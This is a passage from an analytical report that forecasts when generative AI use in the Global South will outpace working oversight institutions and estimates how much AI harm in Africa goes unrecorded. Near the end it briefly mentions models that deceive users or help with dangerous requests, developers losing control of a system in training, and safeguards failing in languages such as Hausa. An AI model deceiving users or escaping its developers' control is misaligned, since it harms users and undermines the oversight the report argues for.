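The length of the gap seems to depend more on whether the authorities could put pressure on the company. Safaricom wanted the central bank's goodwill, and Nigeria's regulator could take away MTN's licence. Facebook had no office in Myanmar, and no regulator there could have held it accountable. The gap was six years for Safaricom, eight for MTN and more than ten for Facebook. Three cases can't prove much, and Myanmar's state was also the weakest of the three, so its gap might have been the longest even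 if Facebook had opened an office there.

### Where AI differs

A chatbot runs on a phone that its user already owns. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* calls AI the fastest-spreading technology in human history because more than 1.2 billion people had used it in less than three years, a count that includes anyone who ever tried it. For oversight, speed probably matters less than the fact that nobody had to ask for permission. Kenya's central bank wrote its letter about M-Pesa because Safaricom had brought it a plan. OpenAI didn't need a Kenyan licence, a mast or an agent, so Kenyan officials had no application to attach conditions to.

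AI also changes after people have adopted it. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored 16 on South Korea's university entrance exam, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. A Korean who opened a ChatGPT account in 2023 was using a very different product under the same name two years later. M-Pesa changed too, but Safaricom asked the central bank before adding salary payments or school fees. If an institute tests a chatbot only once, the results will soon be out of date, so once AI evaluation begins to work, somebody has to keep paying for it.

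An open-weight model may have no operator to license. DeepSeek released its model weights under a permissive licence that lets anyone adapt and reuse them, and Microsoft warns that such systems can spread widely with limited oversight. Microsoft also reports that DeepSeek and Huawei promoted the product in Africa partly by building it into telecom services. Regulators could act through those services, because a phone company that offers DeepSeek can lose its operating licence even if DeepSeek has no presence in the country. A start-up that downloads the weights and rents a server abroad may have neither a local presence nor a licence to lose.

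Finally, AI use is harder to measure than phone use was. Nigeria's regulator could ask a handful of operators how many phone lines they had. Chatbot developers could supply similar counts, but in most countries nobody can require them to, and people who run downloaded models don't appear in any company's records. Microsoft's estimates of AI use rely mainly on data from Windows computers, while Talk Africa reports that 97.6% of Kenyan users rely on smartphones.

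### The forecast of wide use

This calculation is illustrative, not a published prediction. It estimates when 25% of working-age adults in the Global South will use generative AI, and then when a typical country there will have working institutions to test it, record its harms and assign liability.

A threshold of 25% is practical for two reasons. The South had already passed 10% by early 2025, so that date no longer needs forecasting, and the date for 50% depends heavily on the ceiling.

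The 100% ceiling is based on the assumption that voice services and cheaper phones will eventually give everyone access. The 60% ceiling is slightly below the share of people in the South who are online today, which is 65.7%.

The inputs are Microsoft's estimates of AI User Share, which were 13.1% for the first half of 2025 and 16.2% for the second quarter of 2026. The later figure appears in 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news article. Dating each figure to the midpoint of its period places them at the end of March 2025 and the middle of May 2026, 1.125 years apart.

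In the logistic formula, ln(A/(K − A)) rises by the same amount, r, every year, where A is the share of users and K is the ceiling. For a given K, two data points are therefore enough to find r, which can then be used to calculate the date of any later share.

1. With a ceiling of 100%, the quantity was ln(13.1/86.9) = −1.892 at the first date and ln(16.2/83.8) = −1.643 at the second.
2. It rose by 0.249 in 1.125 years, so r is 0.221 a year.
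3. At 25% use it equals ln(25/75) = −1.099, which is 0.545 above its value in May 2026.
4. Dividing 0.545 by 0.221 gives 2.46 years, so use passes 25% in early November 2028.
5. With a ceiling of 60%, the quantities are ln(13.1/46.9) = −1.275 and ln(16.2/43.8) = −0.995, and r is 0.250.
6. At 25% use the quantity is ln(25/35) = −0.336. The climb of 0.658 takes 2.64 years, to the first days of January 2029.

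Use rose by 3.1 points in 1.125 years, or 2.76 points a year. As a useful check, a straight-line projection at that rate would cover the remaining 8.8 points in 3.2 years, by late July 2029.

The same steps give the dates for 50%. With a ceiling of 100%, the quantity must rise from −1.643 to zero, which takes 7.4 years. With a ceiling of 60%, it must rise from −0.995 to ln(50/10) = 1.609, which takes 10.4 years.

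| Method | 25% of adults | 50% of adults |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve, ceiling 100% | November 2028 | late 2033 |
| S-curve, ceiling 60% | January 2029 | late 2036 |
| Straight line | July 2029 | late 2038 |

Changing the ceiling moves the 25% date by two months and the 50% date by three years. Adoption in the Global South is still so far below either ceiling that the two curves have barely diverged.

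A curve with two unknowns will always fit two points, so the fit is not evidence that the curve is right. Microsoft's two estimates between those points provide a small test. With a ceiling of 100%, the curve gives 14.4% for the second half of 2025 and 15.5% for the first quarter of 2026, compared with Microsoft's 14.1% and 15.4%. Starting from the second half of 2025, when growth picked up, would bring the 25% date forward to about June 2028.

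The curve does much worse when run backwards. It implies that about 8% of working-age people in the South were using generative AI on the day ChatGPT came out, when the true share was close to zero. Use must have jumped in the first two years and then grown more slowly, as it did with M-Pesa. A single S-curve can't describe both phases, so the forecast assumes that the slower phase continues, though another free product on the scale of DeepSeek could end that phase.

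The average is also weighted by population, so India, at 17.6% in early 2026, and China, at 16.4%, dominate it. Microsoft puts most of West Africa at 10.1%. Late 2028 is therefore when a quarter of all working-age people in the South will use AI, and most of its countries will probably reach that share later.

### When the institutions might work

The institution date is based on how quickly drug-monitoring centres and data protection laws spread in Africa. Each took about 17 years to go from the first one or two countries to half the continent. The calculation assumes that each AI institution will spread at this pace, counting from when the first low- or middle-income countries had something like it.

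The calculation adds three years after a law is signed, because Kenya's payments law took just over three years to go from the president's signature to rules that bound M-Pesa.

| Institution | Clock starts | Half of countries have it on paper | Half have it working | Gap after November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | November 2024, when Kenya joined the testing network | late 2041 | late 2044 | 16 years |
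| Liability | late 2025, when Kazakhstan and Vietnam passed AI laws | late 2042 | late 2045 | 17 years |
| Incident reporting | early 2027 (assumed) | early 2044 | early 2047 | 18 years |

The differences between the rows are too small to mean anything. They come from the starting dates, and the one for incident reporting is a guess that somebody will set up a general system soon. The figure for evaluation is probably too low, because a testing institute needs specialists who are scarcer than lawyers. The table also compares African institutions with use in the whole South, so if African use passes 25% later than the Southern average, the African gap is shorter than the table shows.

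The plausible range around the 17-year gap for liability is very wide. If governments copy one another and the laws spread twice as fast, half the countries have them by mid-2034 and apply them by mid-2037, making the gap about nine years. If each law takes as long to become effective as Nigeria's SIM register did, 14 years from its start to its purge, the gap is 28 years.

The three older cases suggest gaps shorter than the 17-year estimate, at roughly six to ten years, though Myanmar's is still open. But Kenya and Nigeria had regulators that eventually acted, while the estimate is for a typical country and takes in those whose regulators may never act. A country with an institution as capable as Kenya's central bank was in 2007 could reasonably expect a gap similar to Kenya's. For most others, ten to twenty years seems about right, though that range is a judgement rather than a result.

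Even this is arguably too long, because the calculation assumes that oversight starts with a new AI law. A central bank can supervise a lender's chatbot under its existing powers, and a medicines regulator might do the same for a diagnostic tool. Sector-by-sector oversight would cover some users years earlier, but it would leave out people who ask a general chatbot for advice at home, who are probably most of the users.

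### Kenya, Pakistan and Zambia

Any ranking of countries has to leave out those whose figures are regional averages. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that several countries in sub-Saharan Africa have identical values for this reason. Kenya, Pakistan and Zambia each have their own estimate. Their latest figures are for the first quarter of 2026, so their first and last estimates are only 0.875 years apart.

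For Pakistan, with a ceiling of 100%, ln(A/(K − A)) rose from −2.231 to −2.051, so r is 0.206. It must rise by another 0.952 for A to reach 25%, which would take 4.6 years, until the autumn of 2030. The same steps produce the other dates. The column for people online uses the shares implied by Misra and colleagues' figures, which are 29% in Pakistan, 34% in Zambia and 36% in Kenya.

| Country | AI users, first half of 2025 | AI users, first quarter of 2026 | 25% with ceiling of 100% | 25% with ceiling of 60% | 25% with ceiling at share now online | 25% by straight line |
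|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 9.7% | 11.4% | 2030 | 2031 | late 2033 | early 2033 |
| Zambia | 11.7% | 13.1% | 2031 | 2031 | mid-2033 | mid-2033 |
| Kenya | 7.8% | 8.7% | 2035 | 2036 | 2038 | 2041 |

Zambia has more users today, but Pakistan comes first in most columns because its share is growing faster. If the ceiling stays at today's internet access, Zambia gets there first, since Pakistan would need 86% of its internet users to take up AI. The odds of either country getting there before the other are close to even.

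Kenya ranks last here, which is odd because surveys rank it at the top worldwide. Its dates depend on a rise of 0.9 points between two rounded numbers, and rounding alone could move the 2035 date by about a year in either direction. The starting level is even more doubtful, because the survey ITWeb Africa reported implies that about 15% of adults were already using ChatGPT in July 2025. Starting from that figure, with the same r, Kenya would pass 25% in early 2030.

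Kenya's ceiling is unclear too. The news site Khusoko reports that 74% of Kenyans use social and digital media, twice the online share in the table. Using 74% as the ceiling gives a forecast of late 2035, so for Kenya the ceiling matters much less than the level.

The gap calculation uses the typical institution date of late 2045 for Pakistan and Zambia, but a separate date for Kenya because it already has an AI bill before parliament. If the bill passes at the end of 2027 and takes three years to bind companies, Kenya would have working liability rules at the end of 2030. That would be more than four years before 25% of its adults use AI, based on Microsoft's figures, or about a year after they do if the survey is more accurate.

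| Rank by gap | Country | Wide use (25%) | Liability rules work | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pakistan | autumn 2030 | late 2045 | 15 years (7 to 26) |
| 2 | Zambia | mid-2031 | late 2045 | 14 years (6 to 25) |
| 3 | Kenya | 2030 to 2035 | end of 2030 | 4 years before to 1 year after |

Kenya's good result depends on a bill that parliament may amend, delay or drop. Pakistan and Zambia may have plans that would bring their dates forward, and a forecaster would look for those first. Pakistan's date is also based on the pace of African governments.

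Vietnam's share rose from 23.5% in late 2025 to 26.5% in early 2026, passing the 25% line around the turn of the year. Its AI law took effect in early 2026, so on paper it has no gap, although its courts have barely begun to apply the law. South Africa stood at 23.1% in early 2026 and, on the same method, would have passed 25% around the middle of the year with its AI policy still in draft. Vietnam and South Africa will show much sooner than Pakistan or Zambia whether institutions can catch up.

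### Testing the method on the older cases

M-Pesa is the cleanest test of whether this method would have worked for phones, mobile money and Facebook, because a forecaster in its second year had two customer counts: 175,000 in June 2007 and 4 million in September 2008. Those were 0.9% and 20% of about 20 million adults. With a ceiling of 100%, r is 2.7 a year.

The best available pair of figures for Nigerian phones comes from the end of 2004 and the end of 2005, the fourth and fifth years of service. For Myanmar, the best available pair is about 400,000 Facebook users in 2011 and 7.3 million in 2015.

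| Case | Forecast date for 25% | Actual date | Forecast of later use | Actual later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Pesa, Kenya | November 2008 | about January 2009 | 88% at the end of 2009 | 43% |
| Phones, Nigeria | September 2006 | about February 2007 | 79% at the end of 2009 | 53% |
| Facebook, Myanmar | mid-2016 | late 2016 | 70% in January 2019 | 40% |

The method predicted the date of the 25% threshold to within about five months each time, but its forecasts of later use were 50% too high in Nigeria and twice the actual level in Kenya. This is a fair reason to trust the 25% date for AI more than the 50% date.

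The test is easier than the real task, though. All three technologies were already at 14% to 20% and growing quickly, so the forecaster had to look at most a year ahead. AI use in the South is growing much more slowly, and its forecast is for two and a half years ahead. Comparing the waiting times is fairer. To reach 25%, use took 1.2 times as long as the curve implied in Myanmar, 1.6 times in Nigeria and 2.4 times in Kenya. Stretching the AI forecast by the same factors puts the date between mid-2029 and early 2032.

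Those mistaken forecasts all predicted too much use too soon. Forecasters with no growth to extrapolate made the opposite mistake. Safaricom's 1999 forecast for the Kenyan mobile market, for example, was far too low. People tend to overestimate use when they extend a steep growth curve and underestimate it when they guess how many poor people will ever want a technology.

*AI Diffusion to Low-Middle Income Countries* (Andersson Lipcsey, 2024) compared sixteen lower-middle-income countries with four developed ones and concluded that the gap in AI diffusion was large but narrowing. Microsoft's later estimates of AI use show no such narrowing. The study measured trade links, joint research and the flow of knowledge between firms rather than use, and its trade data ended in 2020. A country can publish more AI research with foreign colleagues while most of its people have never used a chatbot.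 The study also left out low-income countries, where institutions are likely to be weakest, because it lacked data on them.

### Whether AI forecasts run too low

The older cases suggest a later date, but the record of AI forecasting suggests an earlier one. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared his own forecasts and those of superforecasters, researchers and company leaders with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

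In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054, but AI did so in less than two years.

Forecasters made much smaller errors about AI use and revenue. Most expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion may turn out too high. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have had a large effect on output or jobs.

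If use in the Global South is ahead of the forecast by the same proportion as the work-task figure, about 1.4 times, the 25% date moves up to early 2028. That adjustment is generous, because the work-task and revenue figures come mainly from people and firms that can pay, and how quickly models improve at mathematics is weak evidence of whether a farmer in Zambia can afford data.

*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a milder verdict. It found that the median forecast for 2025 was about right on a test of research engineering and on a difficult mathematics benchmark, where the forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. The largest miss was on a cybersecurity test, where forecasters were 20 points too low. The two reviews cover different periods, and many of the errors Todd describes concern 2026, when progress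 continued on a trend that forecasters had expected to slow.

One of Todd's explanations is that he had not fully appreciated that, on a steady curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who extends Kenya's line by about one point a year makes a similar mistake and gets 2041, whereas the S-curve gives 2035.

Fast progress in AI ability affects what happens during the gap more than when the gap opens. If forecasters correctly predict that a quarter of adults will use a free model in 2029 but underestimate what it will be able to do, those adults will have a more powerful tool than any institution planned for.

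### Which assumption matters most

The table starts from the central case, in which use passes 25% in November 2028 and liability rules start working in late 2045, a gap of 17 years. Each row changes only one assumption.

| Assumption | Change | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 60% instead of 100% | 2 months shorter |
| Shape of growth | straight line instead of S-curve | 9 months shorter |
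| AI User Share | true share is half of Microsoft's estimate | 4 years shorter |
| AI User Share | true share is twice Microsoft's estimate | 4 years longer |
| Definition of wide use | 50% instead of 25% | 5 years shorter |
| Spread of laws | twice as fast | 8½ years shorter |
| Time from law to working rules | 14 years instead of 3 | 11 years longer |

The forecast depends most on the institution date, and within that on the time from a law's passage to its first real use. The evidence for that interval is also the thinnest, since the 3-year figure comes from one Kenyan law and the 14-year figure from one Nigerian register. Microsoft publishes a new estimate of AI use every quarter, so the forecast of use will improve by itself.

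Nobody seems to collect the corresponding dates for institutions, such as when each country's data protection office first ordered a company to pay someone. Forecasters could narrow the forecast's range far more by gathering those dates for the 36 African countries with a data protection law than by improving the adoption curve.

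## What unrecorded use means for estimates of global risk

If the forecast is roughly right, a typical country in the Global South will use AI widely for ten to twenty years without an office that reliably records the harm. People who estimate global AI risk rely mostly on evidence from countries that keep better records, so some of their estimates are probably too low. A rough correction multiplies Africa's count of recorded incidents by two to eight, raises the world's count by less than a tenth, and barely changes the estimated chance of the worst catastrophes.

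### Counts, surveys and risk reports

The most direct method is to count incidents and extend the trend. One such forecast, fitted to the AI Incident Database, projects 6 to 11 times as many recorded incidents a year by 2030. It uses a Poisson regression, which treats each year's total as a random count whose average grows by a steady percentage. It lets the growth rate change in 2021, when the counts jumped, and gives recent years more weight. The median path rises by about 45% a year, from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, and the 90% interval for 2030 runs from about 1,250 to 2,500.

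The forecasters got "6 to 11" by dividing that interval by 215, which they give as the figure for 2025 but which is also their total for 2024. Dividing by their own median for 2025 instead gives an increase of about four to eight times. They tested the model by predicting 2022, 2023 and 2024 from earlier data, and its predictions were too low each time, by 5% to 19%. A simpler rule based on recent averages was more accurate for 2022 and 2023 but much less accurate for 2024, when incidents surged. These three tests each looked only one year ahead, so they give little support for a five-year forecast.

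The forecasters predict recorded incidents rather than harm, and they acknowledge this main limit. One person compiled about half of the reports in the database, so the curve partly reflects how much time that person has to enter them. The model treats a country that reports nothing as one where nothing happened, and extrapolates that zero to 2030.

Surveys ask experts for a probability instead of relying on a database of recorded harms. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median answer was a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Respondents can allow for unrecorded harm, but their answers don't show whether they did. The survey also went to people who had published at leading AI conferences, few of whom work in countries like Niger or Laos.

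Developers estimate the risks of their own models by testing whether a model could act against its instructions or help someone build a weapon, and then arguing that their safeguards keep the risk acceptable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Because developers can run these tests before anyone is hurt, this method depends least on reports of harm.

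This depends on safeguards working as well in Hausa as in English, which is doubtful. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text. The companies also largely design the tests themselves and set their own thresholds for acceptable risk.

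These last two works are the broadest scientific assessments of AI risk published in 2026. Both summarise existing evidence, so they have the same gaps. Bengio and colleagues point out that most evidence on harm from AI-generated fakes comes from incident databases rather than population surveys, and that embarrassment keeps many fraud victims quiet. The United Nations panel warns that research on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings. Its examples of areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions include productivity, jobs and biological misuse, but not unreported incidents.

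The agreement between the two works is weaker evidence than it seems, because Yoshua Bengio chairs one group and co-chairs the other, and the panel cites the safety report several times. Eight of the panel's forty members come from African countries, so it has members who know the problem. An estimate of unreported harm would be a useful addition to the panel's first comprehensive report, which is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

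### A correction for Africa

Comparing Africa's share of the world's AI users with its share of recorded incidents gives a rough idea of how many incidents go unrecorded. The calculation is illustrative, not a published estimate.

1. About 5.35 billion people in the world are aged 15 to 64. Microsoft estimates that 16.3% of them used generative AI in the second half of 2025, which makes about 870 million users.
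2. About 880 million people of that age live in Africa. Multiplying each country's working-age population by Microsoft's figure for that country gives about 86 million users, or 9.8% of the age group.
3. Dividing 86 million by 870 million gives Africa about 10% of the world's AI users.

The population figures are approximate, but a 5% error in Africa's would change the result by only half a point. Microsoft's figures are less reliable. Nigeria, Egypt and South Africa account for more than a third of the 86 million users, and Nigeria's figure is a regional average.

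African cases make up about 1.3% of incidents in the OECD monitor and 4.2% in the AI Incident Database. Suppose that AI does as much harm per user in Africa as elsewhere, and that every incident elsewhere is recorded. Out of every 1,000 incidents in the OECD monitor, about 13 are African and 987 are not. If Africa accounted for a tenth of the true total, it would have had about 110 incidents, 8.4 times the number recorded. The same calculation for the AI Incident Database gives 106 incidents against 42 recorded, a factor of 2.5.

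Equal harm per user is only a convenient starting point, and the factor changes a lot under other assumptions:

| Assumption about harm in Africa | Factor for the OECD monitor | Factor for the AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| Equal per AI user | 8.4 | 2.5 |
| Half as much per AI user | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| Equal per inhabitant (18% of the world's people) | 17 | 5 |
| In proportion to income (about 3% of world output) | 2.3 | 0.7 |

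Someone can be the victim of a deepfake or a cloned voice without ever having used a chatbot. Since most of the recorded African cases are deepfakes, scams and fraud, counting per inhabitant suits them fairly well. However, fraudsters prefer victims with money, which is a reason to count by income instead. On that basis, the AI Incident Database already holds more African cases than expected, so its factor is below one.

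Risk also depends on how and where people use AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe twice a month is less exposed than someone whose agent manages a bank account, and AI use in poor countries tends to be shallower. But a wrong answer about a child's medicine does more harm where the nearest clinic is a day's walk away. No study seems to have measured either effect.

The dates don't match either. The incident shares are averages from February 2020 to July 2026, and ChatGPT didn't exist for almost the first three years. Many of the early incidents probably involved technology that few Africans had, such as self-driving cars. A comparison limited to 2025 and 2026 would probably give lower factors. Two to eight is a reasonable summary, but the true factor could be close to one or above ten.

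### What the correction does to the world total

If incidents in Africa were recorded at the same rate as in other countries, the OECD monitor would have 97 more incidents for every 1,000 it has now, and the AI Incident Database would have 64 more. So even if the monitor misses seven of every eight African incidents, the world total rises by less than 10%, because Africa has only a tenth of the users. The correction to the AI Incident Database would raise the median forecast for 2030 from 1,902 to about 2,020, which is well within the forecast's range of uncertainty.

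The correction is much larger if the rest of the Global South records its incidents as poorly as Africa does. About two thirds of the world's AI users live in the South. If the South records only 40% as many incidents per user as the North, the true total is about 1.7 times the recorded one. If it records one eighth as many, the multiple is 2.4. Both recording gaps are probably too large for the South as a whole, because India, Brazil and China have large news industries.

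Both calculations assume that rich countries record all harms, which they clearly don't. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2% said that someone had made fake intimate images of them without their consent. In a country with 50 million adults, that would be 1.1 million people. The incident databases hold only thousands of incidents of all kinds from the whole world. One incident can have many victims, and some respondents may have been mistaken, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap. The factor for Africa therefore measures only how much worse recording is there than elsewhere, and the amount of unrecorded harm everywhere is far greater than the calculations imply.

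Recording will also improve unevenly. The United Nations panel notes that companies selling high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to report serious incidents. Europe's count of recorded incidents should then rise, and Africa's share of the total would fall even if nothing changed in Africa. A forecaster who mistook these changes for changes in risk would conclude that AI was becoming more dangerous in Europe and relatively safer in Africa.

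### Harm that stays where it happens

The correction matters most for harm that stays within one country. Tigrinya has 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The United Nations panel cites machine translations from Tigrinya in which smallpox became syphilis and gonorrhoea became diabetes, and one in which a patient was told that the antibiotics in a drip were insecticides. If a doctor acts on such a translation, the patient may get the wrong treatment, and the error may appear only in the patient's notes.

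An estimate of this kind of harm in Africa could be too low by the whole factor of two to eight. The missing record also makes the harm itself worse, because the translator's developer doesn't hear of the mistake and the next clinic repeats it. Incident reporting is useful mainly because it stops mistakes from being repeated, as it has in aviation.

Even if correcting for unrecorded use raises the global total of harm from AI by less than 10%, most of the harm in Ethiopia could be missing from every source its health ministry consults. A policymaker who sees only the global figure might decide that the correction can wait.

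### Harm that crosses borders

When harm crosses into a rich country, that country usually records it. If someone in Lagos uses a cloned voice to defraud a pensioner in Leeds, the loss can enter British crime figures even if Nigeria has no office that records AI incidents. But the record lacks the method and where it came from, which investigators need to know to prevent similar frauds.

Iradukunda argues that African incident data would protect people elsewhere. The models that fail in Africa are mostly the same ones people use in Europe and Asia, so a weakness found in one place can be exploited in the others. Safeguards that fail in an African language also fail for speakers who live abroad. Terrorist groups also pass on what they learn. Islamic State's branch in Somalia has tested and refined commercial drones there and shared the results with other affiliates.

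Unrecorded misuse adds to global risk by delaying fixes. Suppose a developer takes a month to close a loophole after hearing about it. If the report takes three months to reach the developer, the loophole stays open for four months. If it takes three years, about as long as the account of Boko Haram's chatbot use did, the loophole stays open for 37 months, roughly nine times as long. This overstates the usual effect, because developers replace their models every few months and often close loopholes they never heard about. It is more accurate for open-weight models, since a developer can't recall or repair copies that people have already downloaded.

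The oversight gap probably has a moderate effect on risks of this kind. It gives a method more time to work and spread, but losses in rich countries remain visible.

### When the least protected place sets everyone's safety

Some people worry about the gap for a stronger reason, which is that one unprotected country could endanger all the others. The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out the idea in 1983 with a low-lying island whose owners each build a sea wall on their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall. If h₁ to hₙ are the heights of the walls, then

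safety of the island = min(h₁, h₂, …, hₙ)

and money that anyone spends on raising a higher wall is wasted. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. For other goods the total effort counts, as with cutting carbon emissions, or only the best single effort does, as with deflecting an asteroid.

Another economist, Scott Barrett, applied this reasoning to the eradication of smallpox. Every country had to stop transmission, because one remaining outbreak could reinfect the rest. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. By then rich countries had been free of the disease for years, but they couldn't safely stop vaccinating until the countries with the weakest health services had eliminated it too.

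The argument applies to AI when a single failure anywhere is enough to hurt everyone, and nobody else can make up for it. A released pathogen that spreads between people would meet both conditions. An invented example shows how much the weakest countries could then matter. Say that 150 countries each have a 0.01% chance a year of being the place where such an attack begins, and 40 countries with weaker institutions each have a 0.1% chance. The chance of at least one attack in a year is

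1 − 0.9999¹⁵⁰ × 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 5.4%

If the 150 stronger countries removed their own risk entirely, it would still be 3.9%.

Most AI harms don't meet the conditions for one country's weak protections to put other countries at risk. Fraud in one country doesn't harm people in another unless the fraudsters start targeting them too, and banks there can protect their own customers. With a hosted model, the developer can repair a safeguard for every country at once, so a weak regulator in one country doesn't reduce protection in the others.

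With open-weight models, the weakest safeguard is the developer's. Once a company releases the weights of a dangerous model, someone can misuse it as easily in Berlin as in Bamako, because the developer can't monitor its use in either city. Better oversight in Mali would not change that. A weak state still matters for the physical steps that follow, such as buying materials or renting a laboratory, which police and customs officers have a chance of noticing. That is a reason to strengthen police and customs, but AI evaluation or a register of chatbot incidents would be a rather indirect way to do it.

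### Catastrophe at the most advanced developers

Sceptics can reasonably reply that the spread of AI adds many ordinary harms but hardly changes the extreme risks. In 2025, according to the United Nations panel, 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China. Institutions in those two countries produced 94 of the year's 107 notable models. On this view, if a company in California loses control of a system during training, or thieves steal a model that it never released, the number of Zambians who use chatbots makes no difference.

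Unrecorded use has little effect on estimates of the risk that a developer loses control of a model inside the company. But a model that deceives its users or helps with dangerous requests may do so first in ordinary conversations. If these incidents are recorded, developers and governments can act on them before a more capable model arrives.

How much warning the world loses depends on where the warning signs appear. If they appear at random among users but go unrecorded among the tenth of users who are in Africa, the expected wait for the first recorded sign is about 11% longer (1/0.9). If they went unrecorded among all users in the South, the wait would triple. Both figures are somewhat too high, since the developer of a hosted model can see conversations in every country and the press reports some incidents in the South.

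Warning signs are more likely to appear in some places than others, though. Failures in Tigrinya will show up among Tigrinya speakers, and a jihadist group will test a model's safeguards more persistently than most users. The United Nations panel says AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to make and use biological weapons, but that the extent of the risk from people outside governments is still poorly understood. Evidence of what armed groups ask for, and what they get, would help to settle how large that risk is, but some of the most relevant groups operate where nobody keeps such records. The one detailed account so far, from northeast Nigeria, describes only conventional attacks.

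A simple calculation suggests the size of the effect. Suppose someone accepts the 5% median from the survey of AI researchers and attributes two of those five points to deliberate misuse. If timely warnings could prevent a quarter of the misuse risk, and the oversight gap hides a third of the warnings, the gap adds 2 × ¼ × ⅓, or a little under 0.2 percentage points. All of these inputs are guesses, and someone who thinks misuse is the main danger would get a larger number, but it is hard to choose plausible inputs that add more than a point. Even a fifth of a point matters a great deal if the outcome is human extinction, and incident offices cost little compared with most other ways of reducing that risk.

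### A warning from the Global Health Security Index

Scoring a country's institutions may be a poor way to judge its safety when records of harm are missing. Public health experts tried this just before COVID-19 with the Global Health Security Index. Published in October 2019, it scored countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and it ranked the United States first.

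By June 2020 the United States was among the countries worst hit by COVID-19, along with Britain, Sweden and Brazil. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* notes that Jamaica and Fiji had nearly eliminated the virus despite ranking among the least prepared. Preparedness scores would not capture that islands can close their borders more easily than Brazil can. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared the scores with deaths per million up to July 2020 and found a correlation of 0.31, so the index accounted for about a tenth of the differences between countries. Most published tests reached a similar conclusion, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, and several found that better-scored countries had more deaths.

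Later work found more support for the index. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger European Union countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no relationship, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths (−0.55). The result depended on the date, and a sample of richer European countries can't show whether the index works for poor ones.

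The index's early failure came partly from the death counts, because well-prepared countries recorded more of their deaths and so looked worse. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found no clear relationship between scores and reported deaths after 300 days, once it adjusted for income. When it also corrected for unrecorded deaths and the age of each population, each ten-point increase in the index was associated with about 10% fewer deaths, though the uncertainty ranged from no effect to nearly 20% fewer.

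Comparisons of countries on AI have the same problem. Membership of the testing network or a good mark for an AI strategy is a poor guide to how many people chatbots have harmed. The forecast of the oversight gap has this weakness too, since it dates the arrival of rules and doesn't measure whether they prevent harm. Counts of recorded harm are no better. If Kenya opens an incident office in 2028 and Zambia doesn't, Kenya will soon appear to have the more dangerous AI. To find out which country is safer, researchers would have to ask a random sample of people in both the same questions about what had happened to them, as in the ten-country survey on fake intimate images.
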